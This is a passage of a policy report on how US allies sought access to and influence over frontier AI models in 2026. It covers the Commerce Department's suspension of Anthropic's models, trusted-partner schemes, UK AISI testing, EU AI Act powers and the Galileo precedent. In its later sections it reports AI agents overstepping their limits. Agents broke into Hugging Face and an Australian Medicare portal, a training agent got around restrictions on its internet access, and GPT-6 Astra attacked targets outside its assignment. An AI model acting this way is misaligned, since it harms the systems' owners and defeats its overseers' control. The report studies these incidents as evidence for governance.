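Some of Anthropic's own statements support this caution. The company describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and it concedes that probably no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards). An official who accepted both points could prefer a suspension of a few weeks to the risk of an attack on a power grid, even without proof that Amazon's method was dangerous.

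Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and the result ordinary. It said the researchers had essentially asked Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, which defenders do every day. When the company gave the same material to other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older Anthropic model, could reproduce the code that exploited one of them. If so, the directive did not keep this capability from Chinese intelligence, which could have used Kimi K2.7. Anthropic added that the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviour.

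The company did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe release. It wanted a process set by statute, with clear technical grounds, and warned that applying the Fable 5 standard to all developers would halt almost every new frontier model.

Anthropic's comparison is the most specific evidence available, and the government has published nothing to counter it. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a commercial interest in the results. The tests also covered only one demonstration, while the government worried more about what a better attack might make possible. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which, if true, suggests that the department's specialists were less alarmed than its secretary.

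Some commentators suspected that a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon earlier in the year was another motive. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. The dispute may have made officials quicker to act, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI, with which it had no such dispute, to limit a release.

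### What allied leaders asked for

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend pressing the White House for a British exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, and American officials indicated they were more likely to relax the restriction for everyone than for one ally. Another official told the New York Post that an exemption would be "completely illogical", according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026).

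The official had a point, given the stated reason for the directive. A bypass that worked in the United States would also work in Britain, and a hostile service could recruit or impersonate a British user. An exemption would also have done little for most British users. Americans needed no licence but had still lost Fable 5, because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, and it would have been unavailable to exempt Britons for the same reason. An exemption could have worked at once only for Mythos 5, because Anthropic knew every customer using that model.

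Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded more mildly. He said on 14 June that the cut-off showed the danger of relying too heavily on certain models, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). He blamed nobody for the situation but said that failing to diversify afterwards would be a mistake. British ministers also took the cut-off as a reason to build domestic AI, while Starmer was still asking for access.

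Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said the case underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was more conciliatory when she spoke to G7 leaders and AI executives. She praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly and argued that both sides would benefit if Europeans could safely use the best models, since their financial systems were interconnected. She also described Europe as a leading market for industrial AI, as The National (2026) reported. She appealed to shared interests and Europe's value as a customer, and made no threat.

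Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the summit, called it "a good thing" that American officials saw the danger of such models but described their reaction as in some respects "strictly nationalist", according to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026). He mainly argued that nobody would buy American AI if customers feared that it could disappear at any moment, according to Stargardter's Reuters report, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026). Of the leaders' public arguments, this came closest to a threat, but it concerned what customers might do and did not commit France to any action. Macron was also trying to avert a 100 per cent American tariff on French wine, which gave him another reason to avoid a confrontation.

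Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, attended the lunch with the AI executives. Her government does not appear to have made its own public appeal, so any Japanese request was probably made privately.

### The talks at Evian

The G7 met in Evian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries discussed wider access with the Americans, mainly Lutnick. They considered a scheme to let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences.

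Accounts differ on whose idea the trusted-partner scheme was. CEPA credits Lutnick with pitching it, while Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes it as a compromise, neither purely French nor a ready-made American concession. Lutnick had discussed the proposal with European diplomats, according to Financial Times sources cited in Newsquawk's *The US and Europe have discussed creating a “trusted partner” scheme*. The basic idea predated the summit. Trump's order of 2 June already provided for trusted partners with early access, and Anthropic's programme already had foreign members. At most, the Europeans at Evian won a discussion about including allies on a list that Washington would now control.

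The leaders at Evian were talking to Lutnick, who had signed the order and could withdraw it, whereas the trade ministers had complained to Jamieson Greer about a bill in Congress. On the Monday of the summit, Lutnick also remotely joined part of a meeting in Washington between his department and Anthropic, which ended without an agreement.

The summit's joint statement covered less than the dinner conversation had. According to Stargardter, the leaders promised closer coordination and told finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. Macron also announced a platform for some democracies to define common standards, with a ministerial meeting planned for September, according to *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026).

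Macron said he expected progress on access within weeks, and he was right. He could have made that forecast without having won any concession, because the administration had suggested as early as 12 June that the lockdown might last only a few weeks.

### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. It exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, as well as "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. According to Quartz (2026), the exemption covered roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Chatham House noted that all the recipients were American. A French utility therefore could not use Mythos 5, although a French engineer employed by an approved American utility could.

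The department lifted its controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Foreign members of Project Glasswing still had to wait for Mythos 5, because Anthropic was coordinating with the government over when to readmit them.

The EU had meanwhile found a partial substitute. During the summit OpenAI was arranging for NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to use GPT-5.5. By 1 July the EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, and was still seeking Mythos, Regnier said in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The substitute reduced the harm to European defenders but gave the EU little bargaining power against Washington, because OpenAI is also American and the Commerce Department could have sent it the same kind of letter.

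| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April to early June | Mythos Preview | Selected organisations, eventually in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public worldwide |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | About 100 American companies and agencies |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | A small group of partners known to the US government |
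| By 1 July | GPT-5.5-Cyber | EU institutions, among others |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | The public worldwide |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Selected cybersecurity customers, with other paying customers to follow |

### Why the Commerce Department lifted the controls

Lutnick credited his department's work with Anthropic. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he wrote that they had cooperated to "analyze and approve Fable 5", to ensure "alignment across the US Government" and strengthen American leadership in AI. His account fits the changes Anthropic made during those weeks.

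Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic had already set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past the limit would still be far from anything dangerous. It then trained a new classifier to recognise Amazon's technique. The company says that this classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that the older Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. The change also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during routine programming.

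Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, rapid warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. If the company was right that Amazon's technique was harmless, the new classifier mattered less as protection than as a justification Lutnick could cite for reversing his decision.

The cut-off hurt Americans, which gave the administration a reason to settle quickly. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking it to lift the restrictions. The four House members asked what criteria it would use to lift them and set a deadline of 26 June for an answer. Lutnick cleared the first recipients that same day, though nothing public connects the two. American operators of critical infrastructure regained access first, which suggests that officials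 worried most about leaving American defenders without the tool.

The main negotiation was between the administration and Anthropic, which had far more contact with officials than any ally did. The company's technical staff met officials almost daily in the first days of the dispute, and a White House official told the New York Post that the matter was about "working things through with Dario" (Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive).

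The evidence for allied influence is thin by comparison. Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one. The first relief, on 26 June, did not include any allied organisation, although Lutnick had discussed relief for such organisations at Evian eleven days earlier. The later general relief covered countries that had said nothing as well as those that had lobbied, as happened when Washington dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. The cut-off also lasted about as long as the administration had predicted before any ally complained.

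Macron's warning about lost customers may still have helped, since American companies shared that fear and Lutnick's department exists partly to promote their sales. But new safeguards, Anthropic's promises and pressure from American users are enough to explain why Washington reversed the measure. On the scale used earlier, the allies appear to have had close to no effect.

Allies nevertheless benefited from Anthropic's inability to separate users by nationality. The directive therefore hurt Americans too, and those Americans became what Putnam would call silent allies of foreign governments. This advantage may not last. According to the commentary on Mondaq, Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute so that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. Once a developer can sort its customers this way, the government can cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans,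 and the foreigners would have to object alone.

### Who chooses the recipients

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request, which gave allies an early view of how future releases might work. According to the informationmatters newsletter *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3*, the government approved each partner. The newsletter also reported that the requests had come from the Treasury, the Commerce Department and two White House offices, which were worried about the model's cyber abilities and leaks to adversaries.

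*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 18 July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. How it chose them remained unclear even to Americans. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the "trusted partner" programme as highly sought after in corporate America, but reported that companies were confused about it.

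In the spring the EU could negotiate with Anthropic and obtain an offer, because the company decided who joined Project Glasswing. After June a developer's consent was no longer enough when US officials objected, and the Commerce Department could still withdraw access again. An ally now needed the support of several American offices. It could not easily challenge their criteria either, because there is no published rule to contest when officials make a request to a company.

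Restrictions on later models did not always target foreigners. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September in stages based on customer type and subscription. Selected cybersecurity customers received it first, and other paying customers were to follow, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. An ordinary business in Paris could therefore expect access on roughly the same terms as one in Chicago.

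Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Britain's AI Security Institute also had access to Astra for testing. But that access too depended on Washington. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September the White House wanted American officials to review new models before the institute saw them. The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

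### The search for a standing arrangement

The EU tried to replace emergency appeals with regular talks. In early July an EU delegation was in the United States to settle the scope of a technology dialogue and how often and at what level the two sides would meet. The dialogue was likely to cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. Regnier said in advance that the EU would not negotiate over its own legislation. That ruled out one of the concessions Washington would value most, because the Trump administration dislikes Europe's AI rules.

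Regular talks would let European officials raise the issue of access before a crisis, but would not give them a chance to respond to a 90-minute deadline. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for something closer to consultation, telling Axios that strategic partners should be part of the process so that countries apply similar standards instead of having controls imposed on them.

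Washington has been more willing to organise allies around protecting technology. The EU and several European governments joined the Pax Silica coalition in late June, while the models were still unavailable to them. On 15 November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine coalition partners: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the signatories will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that AI depends on.

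News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that they also agreed to set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later. France and Canada, whose leaders had spoken out in June, were on neither list.

Jacob Helberg of the State Department said that defining these foundations together "lets us protect them together", according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). The signatories thus accepted a shared duty to guard the technology, but no reported term entitles them to use an American model or to be warned before Washington cuts one off. A working group on AI adoption could eventually take up access. Signing gave Singapore little protection against other American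 controls. It signed on 15 November, and the next day BIS singled it out in the new chip rule.

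## Testing and market rules: influence over model release

An ally that wants a model held back usually has to deal with its developer. The company that trains a model normally decides when to release it and with what safeguards, although the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. An allied government can press the company, the US government or both. It can offer to test the model, set conditions for selling it in the ally's own market, or investigate after something goes wrong.

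An ally that wants restraint needs better safeguards for all users, or a release delay long enough for its defenders to fix their systems, because the danger comes from everyone else's use of the model.

### How Britain gets models before release

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have signed up, and ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* also lists xAI.

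Each developer decides how much to show the institute. In 2025 OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some of their guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so the testers could keep attacking.

The institute cannot require developers to hand over a model or stop them from releasing one. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a release if AISI found that a model might seriously help users build weapons of mass destruction. In his reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, and existing protections against chemical and biological incidents, but he named no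 power to stop a release.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described how such a power might work through a "release gate", where regulators would decide from independent tests whether a company could deploy a high-risk model, and could require more tests or stronger safeguards first. Narayan defended the voluntary system in August 2026 but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). A British gate would cover only the British market, however, so a developer could still launch everywhere else.

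Developers cooperate with Britain's AISI partly because it is good at finding faults. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026). Britain therefore has expertise to offer, but developers can hire other testers if AISI becomes inconvenient.

### Safeguards that changed after testing

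The best-documented case of British influence began in May 2025, when AISI started attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web for its user. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released the products in July and August.

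AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of its classifiers. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system. They also set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

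CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* goes further, saying the vulnerabilities would have let users develop biological weapons and OpenAI fixed all of them before release. OpenAI claimed only that some reports led to specific changes. It had also commissioned more than 5,000 hours of other testing, so it might have found some of the vulnerabilities without British help. Even so, Britain very probably improved the safeguards, and users in every country received the improved version.

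Anthropic made a deeper change after government testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations. The company restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic credits British and American testers together, whereas OpenAI described the two governments' work separately, so the British contribution is easier to identify at OpenAI. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American testing centre, presents the improvements at both companies as results of the centre's work in partnership with AISI.

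On the public record, British testing has changed the terms of a release but not its date. Neither company reported delaying a launch because of these tests. A delay could have stayed secret, because the British government refuses to give a "running commentary" on which models it tests, according to another ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament.

Britain did not have to threaten anyone to achieve this, because OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to find the faults and could fix them without giving up a launch. The institute would find it harder to influence the companies if it discovered a danger that only a costly postponement could address.

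### Dangerous capabilities and the decision to release

The cyber tests of 2026 came closer to that situation. AISI had access to Anthropic's Mythos when the model first appeared in April, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. But Anthropic had its own reason to limit access to Mythos Preview, and no public source attributes that decision to AISI.

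OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, after the model had carried out simulated supply-chain attacks in the institute's tests. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so the result did not prove that the public version would do the same. OpenAI could accept the finding and still conclude that its safeguards made release acceptable.

On 1 December AISI published results from a harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the research systems in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had expected the test to remain useful for months.

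OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks earlier. The company said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. It did not say whether the British results had led to those safeguards. The test also overstated the models' abilities, because the network had no human defenders and a configuration error gave the attackers a better starting position than AISI intended.

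Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the results to tell organisations to review their defences immediately. Early access thus helped Britain prepare for a model whose release it had no power to prevent, but the warning became public only after attackers could try the model.

### Washington asks to go first

In September 2026 Britain learned that a voluntary agreement with a developer also depends on the US government. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had the model.

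Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said that Washington wanted to secure American systems first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

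The request was consistent with the exclusive American preview that RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes in the June executive order. But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either the policy was newer than the official implied, or it let the British test a model once the Americans had finished.

The companies had to choose between disappointing the institute and annoying the White House, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. Neither the British agreements nor the American request was legally binding. But the US government could issue another letter like its June one, and Britain had no comparable threat.

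Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Starmer as prime minister, met President Trump in New York that week. On 12 October Narayan announced that Britain would keep pre-release access to the most powerful models. The Telegraph credited his lobbying. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan also credited talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

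The case for allied influence is stronger here than in the June dispute. An American official had stated the policy before Britain won relief from it, and NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes the new access as preferential. Washington therefore seems to have exempted Britain rather than dropped the policy for every ally. But the explanation for this comes almost entirely from the British side, and the Americans may simply have finished their reviews.

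It was also unclear at first how much Britain had gained. Narayan named only one model that AISI was testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra later confirmed that OpenAI was sharing unreleased models again. When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Researchers at the University of Surrey advise governments to negotiate guarantees of access with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would protect Britain's ability to test a model but would not let it block the model's release.

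### What the EU can require

The European Union can set legal conditions for selling a model to its roughly 450 million people. Its AI Act of 2024 applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Since August 2025 developers have had to document new models, give technical information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

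The act adds duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computational operations is in this category, a tenth of the threshold above which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled model weights. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model against attacks, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can release the model without the Commission's approval, so the act does not create Belfield's gate.

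Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties.

| Power | What the Commission may do |
|---|---|
| Request for information | Require documents and answers by a deadline |
| Evaluation | Test the model itself or appoint experts, with access to the source code if needed |
| Corrective measures | Tell the developer to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
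| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

An investigation would normally begin with a request for information. A false or misleading answer can itself lead to a fine. The Commission may evaluate a model if the answers are insufficient or if its scientific advisers warn of a systemic risk. For a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million. A large developer might accept a fine of that size more readily than the loss of the European market.

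Scholars disagree about whether European rules would change the models used outside Europe. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) presents both positions. Christoph argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documentation for Europe, which costs little compared with building the model. Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI developers apply to the model itself, and that companies that sign the code would adopt its safety standard worldwide because making a separate version for each market would be expensive.

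Iradukunda's argument is more convincing for pre-release tests and built-in safeguards, and Christoph's for copyright summaries and paperwork. But a developer can easily vary a filter on its own servers by country, so users outside Europe might get a more dangerous product even if the European safeguard is strict.

### Late launches in Europe

European law has certainly delayed AI products, though the clearest cases came from privacy and competition law.

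- In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it four weeks later, with new privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training.
- Google postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot in June 2023 because the Irish regulator had not received the privacy assessment it wanted. Bard arrived a month later.
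- Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts in June 2024, at the Irish regulator's request. Its assistant reached the EU in March 2025, with fewer functions than in the United States.
- Apple withheld its AI features from the EU in 2024, blaming the bloc's competition rules, and introduced them the next spring.

Meta also excluded EU companies and residents from its licences for some Llama models that could process images, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. A company that does this may be responding to the law, or it may hope that frustrated customers will press European governments to weaken the law.

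The Italian and Irish regulators changed how companies treated Europeans but did not stop the launch in the United States. This is a success if the aim is to protect Europeans' personal data, but it gives little protection against a model that helps attackers. Such delays can also hurt buyers, and a government that has just appealed to Washington for access will hesitate to cut off access itself.

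### American pressure on European law

American officials have publicly opposed Europe's digital rules since early 2025. That February, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could destroy the industry and that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening controls on its technology companies. In August, Trump threatened new tariffs on countries with digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. He also threatened to restrict their access to American chips, which would have meant using the export controls described earlier to press allies to change their laws.

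The Commission answered that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate business on its own territory. On a visit to Brussels in November, Howard Lutnick linked lower American tariffs on steel and aluminium to changes in the digital rules. The next month the US Trade Representative's office threatened to penalise European service companies, and named the AI developer Mistral among them. When the Commission refused to negotiate over its legislation before the technology talks of July 2026, it was therefore repeating a position it had already held under heavier pressure.

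The EU did postpone part of the AI Act that month, giving companies until December 2027 or August 2028 to meet the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants. American pressure may have contributed, but dozens of European companies, including ASML, Airbus and Mistral, had themselves called for a two-year pause in July 2025. The main duties on general-purpose models stayed in place, so Washington did not get the concession that mattered most to American frontier developers.

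Anton Leicht, whose criticism Schwab and colleagues discuss, considers enforcement against these developers politically fragile. The Commission has to weigh a fine on one company against tariffs that could hit thousands of European exporters. American pressure can therefore weaken the act without any change to its text, if officials choose milder measures or wait longer to use their powers.

### Rules in other middle powers

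Most governments in this position have far weaker laws. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. They looked for rules on assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous systems or uses, and reporting incidents. Sixteen of the 20 had rules in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law.

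Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the survey legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Almost every evaluation body, including AISI, lacks the power to act on what it finds. Prohibitions cover what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A rule about use lets a government punish someone who uses a model for fraud, but only after the fraud has happened.

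The survey is a working paper and counts provisions, so its totals can give a minor reporting duty as much weight as a power to ban a product. Its main finding still helps in judging allied influence. An American developer can ignore a national AI strategy with little consequence, but a binding condition on sales at least forces it to decide how much the market is worth. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties in the sample, but their markets are small.

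### After a breach

A government that cannot stop a model's release may gain influence if the model later harms it. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. The breach affected a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and led to an Australian inquiry.

Such an inquiry has advantages over testing before release. The victim is the state, the incident took place on systems under Australian law, and officials do not have to argue about what a model might do. However, OpenAI holds much of the evidence about the agent's instructions and actions. The inquiry can recommend penalties or new duties and can embarrass a company that wants government customers, but it cannot by itself decide what OpenAI releases in California.

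The disclosure had some influence on other allies. Narayan referred to it in October when he announced that Britain would develop procedures to contain incidents with AI agents and help the people affected. The British and Australian institutes had already agreed in May to share information about frontier models, according to the British government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. So evidence from one country's breach could improve the other's tests, though neither government would gain the power to demand changes.

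Foreign regulators had more visible success in January 2026, after people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. Within days X, the social network that carries Grok, restricted the editing of such images. Foreign pressure was not the only cause, because California's attorney general was also investigating. The company could also comply by restricting one function, whereas making an autonomous agent stay within its instructions is an unsolved technical problem.

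### The pauses of 2026

Developers themselves were responsible for the largest acts of restraint that year. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after finding that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic suspended its external cyber evaluations and some of its riskier training for several weeks. By 25 September OpenAI had also paused training and other work in which its most capable models used tools. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

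If allied governments had caused these decisions, the decisions would be the best evidence that an ally can stop a frontier release. Two facts make allied influence plausible. AISI had seen GPT-6 Astra attack targets outside its assignment, and OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for a similar fault, its failure to stay reliably within its authorised scope. Albanese's disclosure also came in the same week as OpenAI's September pause.

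The companies themselves gave other reasons. OpenAI attributed the September pause to an incident on the 20th, when an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because of internal tests. It had also gone ahead with GPT-6 Astra after the British tests of that model, so it is hard to argue that the same results later compelled it to hold back the next one.

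AISI was poorly placed to intervene in any case. It had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its own agents took unauthorised action against real people during a cyber test, and it could resume most of its work only at the end of September (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The White House was also asking OpenAI to keep new models from the institute in the weeks before the reports about GPT-6.1 Astra. Private British or Australian warnings may have reached OpenAI, but no public evidence shows that they changed its decision.

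Although allies also wanted OpenAI to show restraint, American pressure and the company's self-interest explain that restraint better than allied influence does. The Hugging Face attack had already prompted a Senate investigation, and another breach could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and tighter US rules for OpenAI.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. At the end of the month, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham pressed Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about the risks they were seeing in their research. He asked AI companies to be open about those risks and offered them independent evaluation by AISI, which they could refuse.

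## Building alternatives: satellite navigation, encryption and national AI

An ally with little to offer Washington and no way to threaten it can still try to reduce its dependence by building an alternative to US technology. If the alternative is good enough, the lead state may relax a restriction to keep its customers, or negotiate over how the alternative will work. This is the outside option from the earlier bargaining example, except that the ally now has to pay to create it. If the alternative needs parts that the lead state also controls, or if another foreign government can withdraw it, the spending merely shifts the ally's dependence.

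### Europe decides to build Galileo

The US Air Force ran the Global Positioning System (GPS) until the US Space Force took over in December 2019. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the time that precisely timed satellite signals take to arrive. Until 2000 the United States deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, a practice called selective availability, which limited its accuracy to about 100 metres. European airlines and shipping companies were coming to depend on a service that a foreign military could degrade or switch off.

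*GPS versus Galileo* (Beidleman, 2006), a study by a US Air Force officer, says European governments wanted Galileo, their rival to GPS, for better civilian accuracy, independence from the United States and a share of a growing market. President Jacques Chirac of France warned that without Galileo Europe would become an "American vassal", according to *Galileo and GPS* (Lewis, 2004). Lewis saw no chance that Washington would shut off GPS for Europe. Americans therefore doubted the official reason for Galileo and suspected that Europe really wanted commercial advantage or some control over American military operations.

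President Clinton ended selective availability in May 2000. Lewis credits commercial users and the threat of Galileo, and says the White House feared that a degraded signal would encourage other countries to build their own systems. But in 1996 Clinton had already promised to end the practice by 2006, and by 2000 the Pentagon had shown that it could deny GPS to an enemy in one region without degrading it worldwide. Galileo was therefore at most part of the reason the change came as much as six years before the deadline.

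Europe continued developing Galileo because the US Air Force still controlled GPS. On 1 December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, warned European defence ministers by letter that Galileo could harm NATO operations, according to AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001). One planned Galileo signal would use the same frequencies as the M-code, a new encrypted GPS signal for American and allied forces. In a war, the United States wanted to jam the enemy's satellite navigation while its own troops kept receiving the M-code. If the two signals overlapped, jamming Galileo would jam the M-code too.

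The European Commission called the American action on Galileo's frequencies unjustified but said acceptable solutions were possible, according to Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo*. Lewis thinks such letters often backfire because most European defence ministries have less say over civilian projects than the Pentagon has.

In January 2002 a Galileo spokesman described the project as almost dead, blaming American pressure and economic difficulties. On 7 March the U.S. Department of State's *U.S. Global Positioning System and European Galileo System* (2002) said that Washington saw "no compelling need" for Galileo. On 26 March European transport ministers nevertheless approved €450 million for its development, and they expected it to rival GPS by 2008 (RFE/RL, 2002).

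### What each side gave up in 2004

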